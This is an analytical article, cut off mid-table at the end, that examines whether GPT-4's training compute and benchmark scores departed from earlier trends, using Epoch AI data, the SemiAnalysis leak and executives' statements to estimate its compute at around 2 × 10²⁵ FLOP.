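# Did GPT-4 break the trends in training compute and benchmark scores?

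## What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 and what a trend break would mean

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It accepts images and text but answers only in text. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. But Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model "still seems more impressive on first use" than after more time with it.

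When GPT-4 was released, it ranked first of the five models that the research group Epoch AI tracks from that time. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* page now ranks it 187th of 248. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 version, so anyone studying that version today relies mostly on scores recorded while it was running.

Whether those scores were surprising depends on what people should have expected, and the obvious basis for an expectation is the amount of computation used to train the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models, trained on public and licensed text and then adjusted using human feedback on its answers. The report omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. Its charts of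 performance against compute use an axis scaled so that GPT-4 sits at 1, which hides the absolute amount.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its secrecy about GPT-4, competition and safety. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe ...'* (Kahn, 2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment", but that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, joked that OpenAI was no longer open. Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, came closest to describing the model's scale. He told Kahn that its greater size and larger amount of training data seemed to explain part of its improved accuracy, but he gave no numbers.

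### The models beside it

Analysts usually set GPT-4 beside three earlier models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | from March 2022; ChatGPT in November 2022 | never published |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | never published; outside estimate about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

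A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros. Training compute is the number of FLOPs in the final training run, excluding experiments and failed attempts. Counting those can change how models rank. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final run was smaller.

For GPT-3 nobody outside had to guess. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, printed the whole calculation. A model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion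 parameters and read 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The sum leaves out attention, the step in which the network relates tokens to one another, because it typically adds less than 10%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. That is about eight times GPT-3's total. The same arithmetic can't be done for GPT-4 because OpenAI published neither a parameter count nor a token count. The figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of large training runs, is therefore an outside estimate.

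OpenAI said on its GPT-4 release page that it had spent two years rebuilding its training system and had trained GPT-3.5 about a year earlier as a first "test run". It gave no compute figure for either model, so the most quoted comparison, GPT-3.5 against GPT-4, shows how much better the newer model scored but not whether extra compute accounts for the difference.

### Compute, loss and benchmarks

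If the outside estimate is right, training compute grew about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in under three years. On a linear axis with GPT-4 at the top, GPT-3 would sit at 1.5% of the height, and everything before it would be hard to distinguish from zero. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ takes up as much room as the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Growth by a constant factor each year, such as the 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI finds for recent models, then becomes a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend. But a logarithmic axis also makes large differences look small, since a doubling covers less than a third of the distance between one power of ten and the next.

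More compute is supposed to make a model better, and the most direct measure of "better" is loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. Lower is better. Loss falls with compute in a remarkably regular way, and a formula that captures the regularity is a scaling law. OpenAI fitted this one to small models that it had trained in the same way as GPT-4:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent b is negative. If b were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would multiply the avoidable part of the loss by about 0.89 at any scale. The small models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but the fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code with high accuracy.

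Most people care whether a model can answer questions or write working programs, not about loss for its own sake. They measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks graded in a fixed way. Benchmark scores track compute much less closely than loss does. Wei and colleagues collected cases in which models stayed near chance across a wide range of compute and then improved sharply. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and no major change of architecture.

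PaLM's result would have looked like a break to an analyst who had extended the flat line from GPT-3, even if nothing unusual had happened in training. On six other tasks of this kind, Wei and colleagues found that loss improved among the smaller models even though their scores stayed flat. A sudden jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has left the trend.

### Three questions, one invented example

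People who ask whether GPT-4 "broke the trend" may be asking whether its training run was larger than expected from past growth, whether its scores were higher than expected for the compute used, or whether the model was better than expected for its release date.

Suppose the largest training runs in years 0, 2, 4 and 6 used 10²⁰, 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and the resulting models scored 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on a test. Compute grew tenfold every two years, and the best score rose by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, or 10 points every two years. Suppose other models of the period deviated from the compute trend by up to a factor of three, and from the score trends, against compute or against time, by up to four points. Extending the trends to year 8 gives a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and a score of 50%. Three developers each release a model that year.

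| Model | Compute | Score | Run against growth in compute | Score against its compute | Score against its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁵ FLOP | 60% | 10 times larger | as predicted | 10 points higher |
| B | 10²⁴ FLOP | 60% | as predicted | 10 points higher | 10 points higher |
| C | 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% | 10 times larger | 10 points lower | as predicted |

Model A used more training computation than anyone expected, and its scores were normal for that amount. Model B used an ordinary amount but scored far higher than models trained with that amount normally do. Better data or methods could explain its scores, and so could test questions that had leaked into the training data. Model C was expensive to train and scored lower than expected for the computation it used, though its scores would look normal on a chart of scores by year.

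A and B look the same to a user because both score 10 points higher than their release dates predict. Only the training compute figure distinguishes them, so it matters a great deal that OpenAI did not disclose it for GPT-4.

The gaps are also connected. In this example,

gap against date = 10 × log₁₀(actual compute ÷ trend compute) + gap against compute

For A that is 10 + 0, for B 0 + 10, and for C 10 − 10. The sums are exact because the invented lines are consistent with one another, which real ones may not be. Epoch AI credits larger scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024. The rest has other causes, including better methods, so the same compute tends to produce a higher score in a later year. A line of score against compute fitted to old models will therefore predict a somewhat low score for a new one, and ordinary progress would produce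 a modest positive gap.

### What a verdict needs

Here, a trend break is a result further from a line fitted to earlier results than the line's error allows. Including the new result in the fit can hide the break. Suppose an analyst refits the compute line in year 8 with model A's run included. The new line is steeper and gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for year 8. Model A is now only 2.5 times above the line, within the factor of three, so the break disappears even though model A has not changed.

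OpenAI avoided this problem in its own forecasts. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and it registered some predictions about coding before training ended. A later analyst can still attempt a retrodiction, fitting the line only to data from before the model and then checking whether it gives the known result. This is a weaker test than a real forecast, because the analyst knows the answer while choosing the line.

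The error range has to cover both the scatter of individual models and the uncertainty in the slope, which matters more the further the trend is extended. If compute triples every year, it grows 27-fold in three years, and if it quadruples, it grows 64-fold. A run 50 times larger than the starting one would then be nearly double the slower trend's prediction but somewhat below the faster trend's. If the data are too uncertain to distinguish between the two rates, we can't tell whether that run was unusually large.

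Predicting compute from a growth rate also requires a starting point. Suppose the run in year 6 had used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the amount on the trend line. An analyst who starts from that run and multiplies by ten would expect 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in year 8, so model A would use a little over three times the expected compute instead of ten times. Starting from a run below the line would increase the apparent excess and could make an ordinary model look like a break.

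GPT-4's training compute is itself an estimate, which adds another source of error. In the invented example, a twofold error in a model's compute shifts its expected score by three points, which is most of the four-point margin. A tenfold error would make model B look like model A.

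## How outsiders estimated GPT-4's training compute

Analysts can estimate training compute from the hardware used, or from the number of operations needed to train the model on its data. For GPT-4, both methods give about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because nearly all of the inputs come from one leaked report, and there are signs that some of them were calculated from the others.

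### Counting the machines

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. It depends on the number format, since chips work faster with 16-bit numbers than with more precise 32-bit ones. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, which explains how the group fills gaps in its database, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs.

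The calculation is easy when a developer reports its chip time, as OpenAI once did. In 2020 it said that training iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day or 250 of them for ten. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which a V100 has a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, and 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

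2,500 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI did not publish how much chip time it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks. The most detailed came from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published on 10 July 2023, that they had gathered their information "from many sources". They put the numbers behind a paywall, but the details had leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin by the next day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

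One summary that went round, *GPT-4’s details are leaked*, lists about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. With the midpoints of the two ranges, the sum is:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (95 × 86,400) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The low ends of both ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the high ends 2.4 × 10²⁵.

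The summary calls this utilisation "extremely low" and attributes it partly to hardware failures. Developers regularly save a copy of a model during training, and after a failure they go back to the last copy and lose the work done since. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, calculated that one failure can waste 229 chip-days on a cluster of 100,000 chips that saves a copy every 100 steps, with each step taking two seconds. Still, 32% to 36% is within Epoch AI's typical range, so this is no reason to doubt the leak.

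### Counting the model's arithmetic

The size method, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, counts six operations per parameter for each token of training text. According to the leak, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network come in several versions, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The other experts add no compute for that token, so the calculation for GPT-4 should count only the parameters each token uses.

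The leaked summary describes 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each. Each token goes to two of them and also passes through about 55 billion shared parameters. The whole model therefore has about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are active for any one token. The summary puts the training data at 13 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

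The calculation should not use all 1.8 trillion parameters, which would give 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times too much. The 13 trillion tokens include repeats, because OpenAI reportedly trained on its ordinary text twice and its computer code four times. Repeats count toward the total because the chips do the arithmetic again on each pass. Counting only the distinct tokens, of which there would be at most 6.5 trillion, would at least halve the estimate.

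The estimate also depends on what counts as part of the training run. According to the summary, the text-only training was followed by training on about 2 trillion more tokens to teach the model to handle images. Including them would add at least 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 15%. SemiAnalysis's own total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP evidently leaves them out.

The summary also contains at least one error. It gives 560 trillion operations as the compute needed to produce one token, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters is 560 billion. The error doesn't affect the training estimate, but it illustrates the risk of relying on numbers that reached the public second-hand or third-hand.

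### Two methods, one leak

At the midpoints of the reported ranges for training time and utilisation, the hardware and size methods agree to within half a percent. That is suspiciously close, given that the full ranges allow anything from 1.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

SemiAnalysis may have calculated the leaked utilisation of 32% to 36% from its total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would do 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and 6.7 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. SemiAnalysis's total is 35% of the first figure and 32% of the second, which almost exactly matches the leaked range. If the utilisation did come from the total, using it to recalculate the total doesn't provide independent evidence.

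The total could have come from the size method. Two experts plus the shared parameters make 277 billion parameters, before rounding to 280 billion. Multiplying 6 by 277 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens gives 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, very close to the published figure. This doesn't rule out a source at OpenAI who knew the measured utilisation, but the figures are what we would expect if both estimates came from a single calculation.

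In June 2024, Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis repeated the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the run length of 90 to 100 days, but lowered the number of A100s from 25,000 to about 20,000. If the total had been calculated from the number of chips, it should have fallen by a fifth, to roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at the same utilisation. Keeping the old total requires a higher utilisation of between 40% and 44%. Some people believe that OpenAI used only 10,000 A100s, which is also consistent with 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the run lasted about six and a half months at 40% utilisation.

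The leak's figure of 25,000 chips was already circulating when GPT-4 came out. Months before the SemiAnalysis report, commenters on an internet forum took the figure from an investment bank's research note, assumed 90 days of training at 50% utilisation, and estimated about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The parameter count had also surfaced earlier, in June 2023, when George Hotz, a hacker who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The Decoder quoted Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, who said he "might have heard the same" and guessed that such information "is passed around" among people in the field. These accounts make the rumour more credible, but they can't be counted as independent, because Hotz, Chintala and SemiAnalysis could all have heard it from the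 same few people.

Estimates that agree on the total number of parameters can still differ on compute. If GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters and used two for each token, at least 440 billion parameters would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 16 smaller experts, the same total number of parameters gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. In *A Really Big Computer*, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), later used the hardware to estimate the compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He assumed 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days, which implies roughly 50% utilisation.

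### Epoch AI's estimate and its error range

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives the basis for this estimate as "training hardware and training duration". Epoch AI normally prefers to count a model's operations, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing utilisation, but it had no official parameter or token count for GPT-4.

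Epoch AI's database entry for GPT-4 gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which extends from 2.6 times lower than the central estimate to 2.1 times higher. Epoch AI warns that the estimate is rough and rests on much less public information than most in the database.

The group's labels for the estimate are harder to interpret. The list of large models marks it "low-precision", while the *Estimation* page uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" entry, meaning an error of up to 31-fold in either direction, and says the compute figure relies on secondhand reporting. Taken literally, that allows anything from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bottom of that range is only about twice GPT-3's compute and well under a third of PaLM's, which is very hard to believe. But the database has only three classes of error (3-fold, 10-fold and 31-fold), and a model's class depends on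 whichever of its compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, so the interval made specifically for GPT-4's compute is a better guide.

Epoch AI's estimate is probably only partly independent of SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI doesn't identify the reporting it relied on, but its database gives a training time of 90 to 100 days, the same range as in the leak. Epoch AI has inferred some other models' compute from their test scores, but it did not do so for GPT-4. Using an estimate derived that way to judge whether GPT-4's scores were high for its compute would be circular.

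Epoch AI's list of large models, which now includes releases from 2025, still gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. Lee (2025) used this estimate in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* to calculate that a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Nobody seems to have published better evidence in 2025 or 2026. The estimate has lasted mostly because OpenAI still has not disclosed the figure.

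### Statements from other companies

The most specific outside statement came from Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. Its *Inflection-2.5* (2024) announced that the company's new model approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute, but did not give either model's compute in FLOP. Four months earlier, Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) had reported about 10²⁵ FLOP for the previous version, which the company trained on 5,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, GPT-4 took at least about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

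The 40% claim doesn't quite fit Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4. Forty per cent of 2.1 × 10²⁵ is 8.4 × 10²⁴, which would mean that Inflection trained its better model, Inflection-2.5, with less compute than its worse one. Epoch AI considered that unlikely and entered 10²⁵ for Inflection-2.5 instead. For that to be 40% of GPT-4's compute, the GPT-4 estimate would have to rise by about a fifth, which is small compared with the width of the interval.

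It is unclear how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *8th March 2024* (Willison, 2024) that he hadn't known the figure was public. Inflection trained on Microsoft's cloud, as OpenAI did, and its staff may have heard a real number there. They could just as easily have used the published estimates, in which case the 40% would only be derived from SemiAnalysis's or Epoch AI's figure.

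Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips, so its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also in a good position to know. At Nvidia's conference in March 2024, Huang said that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. According to Ernest Chiang's notes, he then multiplied parameters by training tokens and got "30 40 50 billion quadrillion" operations, which is 3 to 5 × 10²⁵. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reported only the lowest figure, along with Huang's illustration that a chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 1,000 years.

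Huang's method was crude because it used the total parameter count instead of the active one and left out the factor of six. For GPT-4 as the leak describes it, these shortcuts happen to nearly cancel, because six times 280 billion is 1.68 trillion, close to the total of 1.8 trillion. With 13 trillion tokens, Huang's multiplication would give 2.3 × 10²⁵. But Huang said only that training took "several trillion" tokens, so the speech supports little more than the general scale.

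Later in the same speech, Huang gave a more useful comparison, saying that a mixture-of-experts GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take 90 days to train on 8,000 chips of the H100's generation (Smith and Bonshor, 2024, *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog*). An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Patel and Nishball reported that AI companies were reaching 40% of that peak on very large models. At that rate, the run would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, but companies were reaching at most 35% of it, which would put the total at up to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

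Huang did not name GPT-4 in that passage, but he did at a trade show in Taiwan a few months later. The Decoder reported that he described training "a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters" on 10,000 of Nvidia's next chips in ten days. Nvidia's use of the 1.8 trillion figure is slight evidence that it is roughly right, since the company would have had reason to avoid a number it knew to be badly wrong. But the figure had been public for almost a year by then, and Huang may have read it in the press.

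### What the reported cost can show

Sam Altman gave the only relevant number from OpenAI. When asked at an MIT event whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it was more than that and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

Converting dollars into FLOP requires a price for chip time. If OpenAI had spent exactly $100 million renting A100s at $1 an hour and run them at 34% utilisation, it would have got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 an hour, it would have got half as much. Both results are inside Epoch AI's interval, but Altman gave only a lower limit on the cost and didn't say which expenses it covered.

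The leaked summary puts the cost at $63 million, using the $1 price. (Its own numbers give $54 million to $60 million, since 25,000 chips running for 100 days make 60 million chip-hours.) That need not conflict with Altman's answer, because adding salaries to SemiAnalysis's rental bill could bring the total to more than $100 million without any extra compute. In a study of training costs, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that chips and staff were the two largest expenses for GPT-4, each costing tens of millions of dollars. Buying 25,000 A100s outright, at around $15,000 each, would cost $375 million.

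So the cost makes a run ten times smaller than the usual estimate look unlikely, but we can't use it to choose between 2 and 3 × 10²⁵. The study by Fattorini and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because it estimates cost from the hardware, and any mistake about the hardware would carry over into that estimate.

### Which input matters most

The estimate is the product of its inputs, so a 10% error in any one of them shifts it by 10%. Some inputs might be further off than others. The table below varies one input at a time and keeps the rest at the values used above.

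| Input | Plausible range | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of A100s | 10,000 to 25,000 | 0.9 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training time | 90 to 150 days | 2.1 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Active parameters | 156 to 440 billion | 1.2 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The upper limit for training time comes from OpenAI's own dates. It released GPT-3.5 in mid-March 2022 and has said it finished training GPT-4 in August. If the machines became free only when GPT-3.5 came out, training took at most about five months. But OpenAI could have started earlier, and forum users who tried to date the run disagreed about whether it lasted three months or six.

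The upper limit for active parameters comes from Hotz's description, with two experts in use. The lower limit comes from Meyer (2024), who noted that GPT-4's total size was reported to be as low as 1 trillion parameters. If the share of active parameters were the same as in SemiAnalysis's description, a model of that size would use about 156 billion per token.

Utilisation accounts for nearly all of the disagreement among the published hardware estimates. The forum users, Hotz and SemiAnalysis all started with 25,000 A100s and about three months, and the gap between 3 × 10²⁵ and 2.15 × 10²⁵ comes almost entirely from assuming 50% rather than 34% utilisation. The estimates agree on everything else partly because they share the same chip count. If that count is wrong, it could cause a larger error than utilisation, since the counts in circulation differ by a factor of 2.5. The number of training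 tokens is also a weak point. The table gives no range for it because the 13 trillion figure comes from a single source.

The lowest values for chip count, training time and utilisation (10,000 chips, 90 days and 30%) give a total of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest (25,000 chips, 150 days and 50%) give 5 × 10²⁵. These totals lie only slightly outside Epoch AI's 90% interval, so the interval seems about as wide as the evidence warrants. Stephen McAleese's forecast of 5.6 × 10²⁴, made before the release, is below both totals.

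Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, GPT-4 used more than three times as much compute as PaLM. At the high end, it used nearly 18 times as much. The estimated 67-fold increase over GPT-3 could have been anywhere from 26-fold to 140-fold.

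## GPT-4 against the growth trend of the largest training runs

GPT-4's training run was 67 times larger than GPT-3's, but AI developers had been enlarging their biggest runs year after year since about 2010. Extending that growth from GPT-3 gives a run of roughly GPT-4's size, while extending it from PaLM gives one about half the size of GPT-4's. Given the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute, neither comparison shows a clear break from the trend, though the one with PaLM comes closer.

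### How Epoch AI measured the growth

The usual figure for this growth comes from a May 2024 analysis by Epoch AI. Epoch AI started with the notable models in its database, those that set a record on a recognised benchmark, gathered more than 1,000 citations, had many users or mattered historically. It had compute estimates for 333 of these models from 2010 to May 2024, up from 98 in a similar analysis two years earlier.

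Most notable models are far smaller than the largest ones of their time, so Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. A model stays in this group even after ten larger ones have appeared. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, preferred the same rule because it depends only on whether the database includes the largest models. If the rule were based on distance from the average, adding a batch of small models to the database would change the list.

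Changing the cutoff from the top ten to anything between the top five and the top twenty makes little difference, and growth since 2010 stays between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year. Changing the type of rule has a larger effect. Epoch AI's older rule, which defined the frontier by how far a model stood above the average of its two-year window, gives only 3.7 times a year on the same data.

The fit itself is a straight line through the logarithms:

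log₁₀ C = a + bt

C is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years, and b is the slope of the line. Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year, so a slope of 0.62 means growth of about 4.2 times a year. To estimate the uncertainty in the slope, Epoch AI drew many random samples from its list of models, allowing repeats, and refitted the line to each one. The resulting intervals describe only this uncertainty, not the scatter of individual models around the line, which is usually much larger.

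| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models, recent | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models, recent | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |
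| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 2.5 to 10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9 times | 3.8 to 6.1 |
| Meta AI's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1 times | 4.8 to 10.1 |

These are 90% intervals, but Epoch AI labels the ones for recent language models and for Meta AI as 90% in one place and 80% in another. It recommends summarising the whole table as growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

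### The slowdowns around 2018 and 2020

The training compute of frontier models fits a trend with one change in growth rate much better than a trend with a constant rate. Epoch AI places the change around the start of 2018, although anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019 is plausible. Since then, compute has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

Epoch AI tentatively offers one possible explanation. In the early 2010s, researchers ran experiments that were small compared with the hardware they could have bought, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that larger networks worked better. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

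The estimate of 4.2 times a year leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind systems for playing the board game Go. They used so much training compute, most of it to simulate games, that including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3 times a year. Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with models built in a similar way, but it makes GPT-4 look closer to the trend. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 3.3 times a year gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2023, less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

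Training compute for language models started far below the frontier and grew more than ninefold a year until GPT-3 caught up in 2020. Since then, compute for the ten largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, much like the frontier as a whole. Extending the faster rate from GPT-3 would have given 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4, eight times the estimate of what it actually used.

In another analysis, Epoch AI split the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018 into three factors. Each year the chips became about 1.4 times faster, developers used 1.7 times as many of them, and training lasted 1.5 times longer. A direct fit to training compute again gave growth of 4.2 times a year.

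### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

To check its trend against known models, Epoch AI started from GPT-3, released in late May 2020, and asked how large the biggest run should have been when GPT-4 came out 2.8 years later. The calculation is

expected compute = starting compute × gᵗ

where g is the yearly growth factor and t is the number of years. Fourfold growth for 2.8 years multiplies compute by about 48, and fivefold growth by about 91. Epoch AI gives the results as 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-4 lies between them.

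GPT-4's training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP was about a quarter below the higher prediction and 1.4 times the lower one, which was 1.5 × 10²⁵ before rounding. The rounded figure makes GPT-4 look twice as large as the lower prediction.

The same formula can be turned round to find the growth that would connect the two models exactly:

g = (2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.14 × 10²³)^(1/2.8) ≈ 4.5

Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies growth of 3.2 to 5.8 times a year. A twofold error in the compute estimate would change the yearly growth rate only moderately, because the error is spread over almost three years.

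Epoch AI repeated the exercise for Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023. The two growth rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 5 × 10²⁵. That estimate is based partly on Gemini Ultra's benchmark scores, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

GPT-4's training run was not unusually large by OpenAI's own standards either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the typical increase in training compute from one GPT generation to the next at roughly a hundredfold, and the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 67-fold. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the flagship GPT models grew by a factor of 10.9 a year, but the estimate is based on only five models and has an interval of 4 to 63.

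### Starting from PaLM

GPT-3 was almost three years old when GPT-4 came out. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022 with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was a much more recent large run. If the largest run had grown 4 to 5 times a year from PaLM, it would have reached 0.9 to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, about half of GPT-4's estimate, and would have taken another five to seven months to reach GPT-4's size.

Much of this gap comes from PaLM. Extending the trend from GPT-3 to PaLM's release in April 2022 gives 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so PaLM used only 40% to 60% of the expected compute. Compute grew about threefold a year from GPT-3 to PaLM, then nearly tenfold a year from PaLM to GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore back on the trend, or slightly above it at the slower estimate of trend growth.

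We would expect this if training runs scatter around a trend line. Only a few companies could afford a run on this scale, and each did one every year or two, so the record rose in uneven steps. But PaLM was the obvious reference for anyone following the field in 2022, and they could fairly call GPT-4 larger than expected.

The comparison is also more sensitive to errors in the compute estimate, because the same error changes the growth rate much more over eleven months than over 2.8 years. The low end of GPT-4's interval, 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is a little below the prediction from PaLM, so GPT-4 may not have used more compute than predicted. The high end is four to five times the prediction.

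Starting the trend from AlphaGo Zero changes the answer even more. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of 2017. Five years of fourfold annual growth from AlphaGo Zero would give more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the estimate for GPT-4, so by this measure GPT-4 was years behind the trend.

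### Release dates and training dates

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, an unusually long wait. When Cottier and colleagues did not know when a training run ended, they assumed it ended about 60 days before the model was published.

August 2022 is the better date for judging when a company could do a run of this size. But the starting model's date has to be adjusted in the same way, or the comparison will exaggerate GPT-4's lead. The table below moves the dates for GPT-3 and PaLM 60 days earlier, an approximation because their exact dates are uncertain, and uses growth of 4 to 5 times a year throughout.

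| Starting point | Dates | Expected compute | GPT-4's estimate relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|
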